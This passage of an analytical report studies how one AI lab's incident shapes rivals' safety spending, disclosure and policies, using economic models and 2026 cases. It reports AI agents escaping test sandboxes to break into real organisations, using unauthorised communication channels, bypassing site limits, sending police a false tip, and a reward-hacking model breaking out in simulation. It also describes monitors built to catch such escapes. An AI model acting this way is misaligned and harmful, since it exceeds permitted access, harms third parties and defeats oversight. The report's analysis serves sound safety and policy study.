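Under contagion, the lab spends less on safety than is best for the industry, because it ignores the 50 that its rivals would lose. Under substitution, it spends more than is best for the industry, because half of what it would lose goes to its rivals. The industry as a whole would lose only 50, so it would accept twice the risk.

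Neither sum includes harm to outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the people in Grok's images. If an incident also did $1 billion of harm to outsiders, the best amount for the lab to spend, counting everyone's losses, would be $5.44 million under contagion and $5.35 million under substitution. The lab's $3 million is far too low in both cases, and its 1% risk is more than ten times too high. Substitution makes a lab "overspend" only relative to what would maximize its industry's profits.

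A lab also can't lose more than it has, so beyond a certain size, a worse disaster doesn't increase its loss, *L*. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason.

### What changes for the other labs

The lab's own calculation does not include *R*, so the prospect of contagion gives it a reason to want careful rivals but no direct reason to be careful itself. Once a rival has had an incident, nothing the lab spends on safety can change how many customers it has already lost or gained. The lab's best choice changes only if the incident changes its estimate of *p*, its potential loss *L*, or the cost of safety work.

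| After the rival's incident | Change in the model | Best amount of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | – | 3.00 |
| The lab thinks its own system is riskier | Chance without safety work rises from 20% to 40% | 3.69 |
| Regulators and the press watch it more closely | *L* rises to 150 | 3.40 |
| It gains customers | *L* rises to 115 | 3.14 |
| It loses customers | *L* falls to 85 | 2.83 |
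| Delay becomes more expensive | Each $1 million of safety work also loses $0.5 million in sales | 2.59 |

A lab has the most reason to raise its estimate of *p* when its own model resembles the one that failed. If it blames the failure on the rival's sloppy management, it may see no reason to change its estimate.

The incident may also teach the lab how effective safety work is. If it suggests that such work is half as effective as the lab had thought, so that *p*(*s*) is 0.2e^(−0.5*s*), the lab's best spending rises to 4.61. But if the work turns out to be only a twentieth as effective, the best spending is zero, because it no longer pays for itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A lab that reads about a rival's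 well-tested model going wrong could reasonably decide to test much more or conclude that more tests would waste money.

Scrutiny raises *L* if regulators punish the next incident more harshly or customers give it more attention. But *L* can also fall, because part of a lab's potential loss is the business that would go to a safer rival, and a rival that has just had an incident no longer looks safer. If half of the original *L* of 100 would come from customers moving to the rival, and half of those customers would now stay, *L* falls to 75 and the best spending falls to 2.71. Anthropic may have been in this position in July 2026, when it disclosed its models' break-ins nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

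Scrutiny can also push a lab towards the kinds of safety that outsiders notice. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found that 39% were about improving human feedback, which helps to stop chatbots from offending users and makes them more useful. None was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. The companies may have done other work that they didn't publish, but their published research focused more on problems that customers could see.

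A lab that gains customers after a rival's incident (substitution) becomes more careful because it has more business to lose, while one that loses customers (contagion) becomes less careful. The effect is small. A 15% gain in customers raises safety spending by less than 5% and lowers the chance of an incident from 1% to 0.87%. If the harm from an incident grows in proportion to the number of customers, the expected harm doesn't change, so the public is no safer.

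A rival's incident could raise or lower the reward for speed. Customers who leave the rival may choose a new supplier within days, so a lab might rush out a model to win them. But if the rival has to withdraw its best model for a year, the lab can take more time.

Several of these changes will usually happen together. Suppose an incident raises a lab's estimate of its own risk by 50% and its potential loss by 20%, but a rush for customers doubles the full cost of safety work. The best amount of safety work falls from 3.00 to 2.89 (the logarithm of 20 × 1.5 × 1.2 ÷ 2), so the lab would do slightly less of it even though it is more worried about an incident.

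### When a clean record earns nothing

A higher *L* makes labs more careful only if outsiders can tell which labs are careful. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models customers who see only part of each company's record, so they judge a company partly by what they have heard about it and partly by how its group has behaved. Customers would ignore the group's reputation if they saw each company's record perfectly, and no company would gain by behaving well if they saw none of it.

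Tirole's main example is corruption, but the reasoning also fits companies that cut corners on safety. Some companies in a group are always careful, some are always careless, and the rest do whatever is most profitable. The group can stay mostly careful or mostly careless, because each situation can sustain itself. When most of the group is careful, customers trust any company with a clean record, which gives the profit-driven companies a reason to be careful. When most of the group is careless, customers distrust even companies with clean records, so the profit-driven companies gain nothing from a clean record and cut corners.

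Contagion could therefore make innocent companies less careful. Suppose that cutting corners saves a company $10 million a year, and that a trusted company earns $50 million a year more than a distrusted one. Customers have a 30% chance each year of knowing about any past carelessness, and the company values next year's profit at 85% of this year's. Cutting corners then has an expected cost of 0.85 × 0.3 × 50, or $12.75 million a year, so the company does better by being careful. If a scandal leaves customers distrusting every company, it has no trust left to lose, and cutting corners gains it $10 million a year.

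In Tirole's model, a single bad year can do permanent damage. With the same numbers, suppose that 20% of companies are always careful, 10% are always careless and 70% do whatever is most profitable, and that new companies replace a tenth of the total each year. At first, customers can be 92% sure that a company with no known faults is careful. Then, for one year, carelessness becomes so profitable that all of the 70% choose it. Those companies stay careless afterwards, because customers may find out about the bad year anyway and further carelessness doesn't make that more likely.

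A year later, customers can be only 34% sure of a company with no known faults. Even if all the new companies behaved well, this figure would take nine years to reach 70%. If customers insist on 70%, a new company would have to be careful for eight years before anyone trusted it. With these numbers, it earns more by cutting corners from the start, so customers remain suspicious indefinitely. One year of tough enforcement wouldn't help either, because the distrust would outlast it.

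The published version, Tirole (1996), likewise traces a group's reputation to its history rather than to a trait its members share. But AI labs probably have a better chance of recovering than the companies in this example, because the permanent damage depends on customers not knowing how long a company has existed, and therefore how many chances it has had to misbehave. There are only a few leading AI labs, and large customers follow each closely.

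Tirole also considers a manufacturer whose buyers can't tell which worker made a product. The workers still have a reason to be careful because the manufacturer can dismiss them, whereas an AI lab can't dismiss a careless rival.

### Races to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the reward for speed in a race between several teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams, or how much they mind losing to each other.

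If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *e* is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the second team's is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If an incident sets the second team back to 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5. If the incident sets the leader back to 0.7 instead, its lead and safety level both fall to 0.1.

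By this logic, an incident at a trailing lab should make the leader more careful, while an incident at the leading lab could make the race closer and more dangerous. An incident could also raise *e*, because a lab that comes to see its rival as reckless may become more determined to win and so take more risks.

An incident that removes a competitor usually reduces the danger. The chance of disaster falls from 67% with three teams to 50% with two if *e* is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which an industry split among more companies puts more of its resources into speed.

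In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut back on safety even though a disaster would ruin all of them equally, which is the strongest possible form of contagion. But the model has only one race and one possible disaster, so the teams can't learn from smaller incidents.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with almost the opposite assumption about who suffers. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. Two safe companies earn 1.0 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2.0 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. The only downside of being unsafe is a growing risk of a later setback for that company alone. The game models pure substitution, so a company has no reason to mind its rival's carelessness except that it makes the rival faster.

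Scrutiny can offset the reward for speed. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race in which regulators may catch companies that skip safety work. Suppose skipping it makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning is large. Two companies would both earn more by being safe if the risk of disaster from unsafe development is above 33%. Without a regulator, though, the model predicts that they will choose safety only if the risk is above 78%. The paper calls the range between these figures a "dilemma zone", where the companies race although both would gain from being careful.

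If regulators catch half of the unsafe companies and stop their work, the risk threshold in the formulas falls from about 78% to about 24%. A rival's incident that leads regulators to look harder could therefore make a lab more careful even if it changes nothing about the lab's own system. Bova and colleagues worry that regulators could go too far, because at risks between 24% and 33% the companies would earn more without the extra caution. That calculation counts only the companies' earnings, so harm to the public could justify the lower threshold.

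### Whether a scare makes rivals slow down

Even without a regulator, companies can sometimes avoid a race if a disaster would hurt them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

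Suppose racing would make both companies' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as the companies could. If they slow down to match its pace, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant once AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies do better by slowing down if that risk is more than about 10% a year.

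Each company must also be willing to hold back when it could get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and a slower pace is the only stable outcome when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, so each company may race simply because it expects the other to.

A frightening incident at one lab could therefore slow both labs down if it convinces them that the shared risk is high enough. If they think the risk is in the middle range, each would also need some reason to expect restraint from the other. The companies in the model already know the risk, so applying the model to incidents assumes that real labs would revise their estimates afterward, and in the same direction. The model also counts only the companies' own lost profits. They would slow down more readily if they also considered harm to everyone else.

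The two race models lead to different conclusions about whether labs should know more about each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that sees a close competitor takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival responds. Teams in the first model choose their safety level once, while companies in the second can keep reacting to each other. The second assumption seems more realistic, since real labs continually react to each other. If so, an incident that exposes what a lab's unreleased models can do may make mutual restraint easier.

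Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat safety as a cooperation problem in which two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. They list five things that make responsible development more likely: trust that the other company will do the same, a large gain if both do, a small loss from being the only careful one, a small gain from being the only careless one, and a large loss if both are careless. They call the last "shared downside", and contagion is one source of it.

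Suppose two companies each choose whether to be responsible or careless. Each earns 10 if both are responsible and 5 if both are careless. If only one is responsible, it earns nothing and the careless one earns 8. A company should then be responsible if it thinks the other is at least 71% likely to be. Now suppose an incident shows that carelessness by both would be much more damaging than they had thought, so that each would earn only 2. The 71% threshold falls to 50%. But the same incident may also show that the other company is careless. If a company thought its rival was 75% likely to be responsible and now thinks 45%, it will stop being responsible, even though it has more to lose if both are careless.

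The argument also depends on a substantial advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. An incident at the first company is one such mistake and could make rivals less eager to go first.

### Competing to be the safer supplier

Competition can also increase spending on safety if an accident sends customers to a rival. Tsoy finds this in an analysis of businesses that build products on the same AI model and pay for the resulting accidents. There, a business's profit rises when its rivals' costs rise, including the costs of their accidents, which is the case of negative *R*. Each business therefore spends on safety partly to take customers from the others, and their combined profits would be higher if they all spent less on it.

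The size of the effect depends on how many businesses compete and how similar their products are. For example, five businesses might sell close substitutes (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and face accident costs that are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training data. By Tsoy's formulas, they would choose 1.9 times as much of this data as would maximise their industry's profit. But adding more competitors lowers the amount each business chooses, because each earns less and so gains less from avoiding accidents.

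The company that supplies the AI model has weaker incentives because its fees give it only part of the benefit of its safety work. Suppose each business negotiates its own subscription fee, the supplier gets half of the gain in each negotiation, and its safety work carries over only partly to the businesses' particular uses (0.5 on Tsoy's scale). While the businesses also do their own safety training, the supplier collects only a quarter of the amount of safety data that would be best for the industry. The businesses would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but negotiating separately gives them no incentive to do so.

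Tsoy also gives the clearest case in these models of a rival's incident that only enriches the other labs. In this sketch of a market with several suppliers of AI models, competition lowers suppliers' fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. An incident that made one supplier's model less attractive would then let the others charge more without giving them any reason to be more careful.

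This result assumes that accidents don't damage suppliers' reputations, which is hard to believe of OpenAI or Anthropic. In an extension that makes the supplier liable for accidents, dividing existing liability differently changes fees but not the level of safety. New liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the cost mainly reduces profits, and safety investment may fall.

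The analysis excludes catastrophes and leaves direct harm to consumers out of its main measure of welfare. Tsoy's results are therefore most useful for routine errors, such as bad advice from a travel agent's chatbot, where the business that made the error can lose the customer.

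## What labs did after their rivals' incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what they did next, so readers can check whether they acted because of a rival's incident or for another reason.

| Date (2026) | Event | What prompted it |
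|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents broke into Hugging Face | Its own security alert, after Hugging Face had reported the attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic stops its hacking tests and searches past ones for break-ins | OpenAI's disclosure |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | That search |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 | The institute's own tests |
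| August | Meta confirms a break-in | Unclear |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report and describes a pause in training | Its own incident and its next model |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes its own pause in training | Mainly its own incidents, partly OpenAI's |
| 5 September | OpenAI promises rules for disclosing misbehaviour | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth break-in | Preparing records for an outside reviewer |
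| September | Google confirms break-ins at three companies | Unclear |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six more cases | Its new disclosure rules |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports unintended actions on real websites and suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Its own findings |
| 16 October | OpenAI adds four cases, for a total of 19 | Its new disclosure rules |

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

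OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar break-ins in its own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents. In each, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model then attacked a real organisation while trying to complete an exercise.

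The earliest of these attacks happened in April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's incident, quite possibly nobody would have found the break-ins for months. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one lab's incident can make another more careful.

The search was quick, though, and missed some records. In August Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a batch it had overlooked. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four.

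OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to look for the same fault, a test environment that should have been sealed but wasn't. Preparing for an outside review later led Anthropic to search more widely. Starting with the reported fault was sensible, but a lab that checks only for a rival's fault may miss problems the rival didn't have.

In its July report, Anthropic urged other labs to do similar reviews. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August, and *The Indian Express* reported Google's in September. The timing is consistent with labs searching because other labs had found something, but also with journalists asking every lab the same question.

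### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI says it made its changes because of its own incident. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company also locked away the research model mainly responsible and moved staff to safety and security work. It paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

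The same report attributes the new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and, separately, to the abilities of an upcoming model, Astra. It doesn't mention Anthropic's disclosures, which were almost four weeks old by then. OpenAI might still have learned from them, but only OpenAI's influence on Anthropic is documented.

OpenAI had also had a private warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating through a channel they were not supposed to have and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the team's observations meant, and the tests resumed. Anthropic reacted to a competitor's public incident within two days, while OpenAI took nearly two months to react properly to its own private one. Publicity probably explains some of this difference. A colleague's report is much easier to overlook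 than a front-page story about a competitor, especially when the story describes exactly what to look for.

### Who got the labs to disclose

AI companies rarely respond in public to their own incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in a public database and found only 48 with an official response from a company or person allegedly responsible. Many incidents at large technology companies drew few or no formal responses, even though the company involved was publicly known. There was tentative evidence that victims got more substantial responses if they were organisations rather than individual users. The victims in July were mostly organisations, which may be one reason the labs said so much.

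Anthropic was already the more open of the two leading labs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew on 24 incidents that labs had described publicly in enough detail to assess. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (reports published with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. An AI agent searched for the incidents and may have missed some, and a lab that writes longer reports will naturally include more incidents. Even so, OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, a big increase from three.

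Outsiders seem to have caused most of that change. In early September, a group of researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism over Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the episode resembled cases it had already shared, and admitted that standards for what it would disclose were overdue.

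In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) listed questions that OpenAI's technical report left open. Later, on 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached a dozen more websites. It also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University.

A week later, OpenAI published six cases and began a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under the new disclosure framework. The October batch involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the four cases critical, yet it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

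Four days after OpenAI promised disclosure rules, Anthropic announced that it too would regularly publish what it learned about its models' behaviour. Neither company credited the other. The labs may have been competing to look open, or both may have been responding to the same criticism.

A rival's incident can give a lab a reason to disclose its own, even if the lab cares only about its reputation. Suppose a lab has found an incident that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it would cost $30 million in lost business, while exposure by someone else would cost $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 20%, silence has an expected cost of $20 million, so the lab keeps quiet. Then a rival has a similar incident. Reporters and researchers start looking for others, which raises the chance of exposure to 40%. The lab's incident also looks less shocking beside the rival's, which lowers the cost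 of disclosure to $20 million. Silence now has an expected cost of $40 million, so the lab should disclose. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning could explain why Anthropic published so soon after OpenAI. It explains less well why Anthropic looked for incidents in the first place, since a lab that never searched would not find any to disclose.

### Which new safeguards came from the rival's incident

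Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lets readers separate some of the causes. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

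Most of these changes addressed Anthropic's own failure, a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI's models had found an unknown flaw in a sealed environment and escaped through it, which is harder. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure showed it should also strengthen the environment itself. Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to more robust isolation and used unreleased models to look for ways out so that it could close them. Its own incidents had not involved that weakness, so this is the clearest case of a lab adding a safeguard because of a competitor's incident.

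OpenAI's openness also helped Anthropic run an experiment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on details OpenAI had published. The model broke out and attacked simulated outside systems. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing the details. A short statement that "an incident occurred" would also have warned other labs, but given them much less to test.

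Anthropic had taken some precautions before OpenAI's incident. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. So treating all of Anthropic's safety work in 2026 as a reaction to OpenAI's incident would greatly exaggerate the incident's effect.

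Anthropic also set conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The tests should have no internet access by default, the instructions should state which systems are out of bounds, and someone should monitor the runs as they happen. The UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

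OpenAI's main new rule requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning during all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already had this kind of monitoring in July but had not turned it on for those tests.

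Anthropic took its strictest step in October, in response to its own models' behaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and the company briefed the White House. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

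On 18 July, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing while performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic's search that month covered only hacking tests, so it did not include this one. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It plans to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

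### Releases that continued

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing some training, slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but that "neither is stopping". The labs would probably be producing fewer new models if the incidents had frightened them badly.

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, the same day it identified its first three break-ins. There is no sign that the discovery delayed the launch. The release was not necessarily reckless, because models on general sale have safeguards that the tested models lacked, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

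Labs also released several models in the autumn. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5. Astra had not been released by late August, but by 17 November the research group Epoch AI was comparing an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI also found that Fable 5.2's combined benchmark score was above the earlier trend, so labs were not just releasing small updates more often.

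The pauses may have had effects that these dates don't show. A lab trains a model well before releasing it, so a pause in August may delay a model planned for the following year. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused significant cost and delays to its research, but gave no figure. Still, outsiders can see the labs' caution mostly in how they test and monitor their models. Customers waiting for the next model would have noticed little, and businesses kept buying from both leading labs.

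### How each lab described the other's trouble

In its July report, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its findings, then listed how Anthropic's case differed. It said that it had found the break-ins by searching for them, and that its models had used an open path rather than breaking out. It described the problem as closer to an operational mistake than a failure of *alignment*, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It also said that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

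These responses could be sincere and still work as advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrasing Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

On 9 September Anthropic undercut the most flattering parts of the comparison, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. Closer study suggested that the models had been biased towards concluding that the real internet was a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns from earlier points in the test. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's decision to publish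 those figures suggests that it was not interested only in winning OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI, by contrast, called the incident a warning for the whole industry and predicted that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon have similar abilities. Anthropic had defended Fable 5 in much the same way in June. Each company described the problem as general when it was under suspicion, but Anthropic stressed the differences when the first suspicion fell on OpenAI. Both descriptions can be accurate, but customers should not rely on either lab to tell them whether another lab shares a fault.

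### Lawsuits as a warning to other labs

Lawsuits could give rivals a stronger reason for caution than embarrassment does. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. *Tech Policy Press* reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege in their complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. Any lab with a popular chatbot could face similar claims, but these suits give labs little reason to change how they test agents.

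California's suit of 16 November is more relevant to the break-ins. It alleges, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under American negligence law, a company's duty to prevent a harm depends largely on whether it should have foreseen it. Before July 2026, a lab could argue that nobody expected its agents to escape from a test and attack a third party. OpenAI's disclosure made that argument much weaker for every lab. A rival's incident can therefore increase a lab's legal risk even if the lab's own systems haven't changed.

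Suppose a lab thinks a break-in by its agents would have a 10% chance of leading to a $500 million judgment. Its expected legal cost per break-in is $50 million. If a rival's well-known incident makes foreseeability easy to prove and the chance rises to 30%, the expected cost rises to $150 million. The lab can reduce its total expected cost by preventing break-ins, but also by keeping them secret.

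Secrecy is the worrying response, because a lab's admissions can be used against it in court. OpenAI concedes in its August report that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and a plaintiff could quote that. Other labs' lawyers may advise them to publish less. But a lab that hides an incident and is found out will look worse to a judge, as Cruise did to California's regulators.

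The California suit came almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't have caused the searches and pauses of July and August. The labs may already have feared such a suit, though neither gives this as a reason. How much the case deters other labs will depend on whether California wins and whether the court treats OpenAI's failure as ordinary carelessness or as a problem specific to OpenAI.

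### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some of the leading labs' written policies for severe risks let a lab lower its standards in response to what a rival does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

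Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. It would also have to press the American government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise says that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies revise these documents, so any of these clauses may have changed since the date given.

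The reasoning is partly sound, because a lab's caution achieves less when a rival's model can do the same thing. But the lab that benefits from relaxing its rules also decides whether the condition for relaxing them has been met. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival at least limits how far its standards could fall. If a rival's safeguards stopped half of all attacks and OpenAI's stopped 90%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably but would still have to stop more than half.

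The break-ins of 2026 did not really test these clauses. OpenAI's clause concerns a system that a competitor releases, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In their July and August reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic used the other's failure as a reason to relax anything. A better test would be an incident showing that a rival had been selling a dangerous model with weak safeguards and gaining customers as a result. Other labs would then face commercial pressure to match the rival, and they could cite such a clause as a respectable reason for doing so.

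### What companies tell their investors

Public companies must warn American investors about risks that matter to the business. If AI incidents made companies more careful about what they admit, these warnings should change afterwards. *Whose Risks Count?* compared incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, it had filings from both before and after.

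| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In 1,049 cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident, and it did so by its next regular filing in only 99 of them (about 9%). Only 1% of all the incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Since companies so rarely change their warnings after their own incidents, they probably don't do so often after a competitor's.

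The share that nobody disclosed falls from half to 42% if the study uses seven broad categories of risk instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts. The kind of harm matters more. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. For instance, when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites, Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after.

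Agent break-ins are security failures, the kind of harm that companies disclose most. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded during the period studied, and their long public reports on the break-ins were mostly voluntary. Once Anthropic is listed, it could face legal claims if its filings mislead investors.

The study's coders recorded whether each warning described a harm as a possibility, as something the company had experienced, or as something that had happened elsewhere. The study did not examine how often companies added the last kind of warning after a competitor's incident, but a researcher could use its data to find out.

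In at least one case, public exposure led AI companies to fix a fault but did not clearly lead their rivals to do the same. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested facial analysis software from three companies that an earlier audit had criticised. The companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still got 31% and 23% of those women wrong about half a year after it came out. Nobody had measured their error rates before, so they may have improved somewhat, but a public description of the fault had not been enough to make them fix it.

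## How industries with a shared reputation police themselves

When one company's accident costs the others business, each has a reason to pay for the others' safety, though it also has an incentive to let somebody else pay.

Suppose ten companies share a reputation, and each can make a safety upgrade that costs $10 million a year. The upgrade cuts a company's own expected losses from accidents by $3 million a year and each of the other nine companies' expected losses from contagion by $1 million, so it saves the industry $12 million a year. The table uses these invented numbers to show what one company gains or loses in a year.

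| What the other nine do | The company upgrades | The company doesn't upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| All upgrade | +$2 million | +$9 million |
| None upgrade | −$7 million | 0 |

All ten companies would be better off if they all upgraded, but each one gains $7 million a year by not upgrading, whatever the others do. To solve this, the industry has to find out which companies haven't upgraded and make that cost them more than $7 million a year.

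Self-policing works only if rivals lose more from an accident through contagion than they gain through substitution. If each rival instead expects to gain $1 million from the careless company's accidents, the upgrade costs the rivals $9 million in total by preventing those accidents. They then have no reason to inspect the careless company and may prefer it to stay careless.

### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

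In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Until then, many utility managers had thought of a nuclear plant as much like a coal plant and paid attention only to its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. After the accident, electric utilities' shares fell as a group, and regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades.

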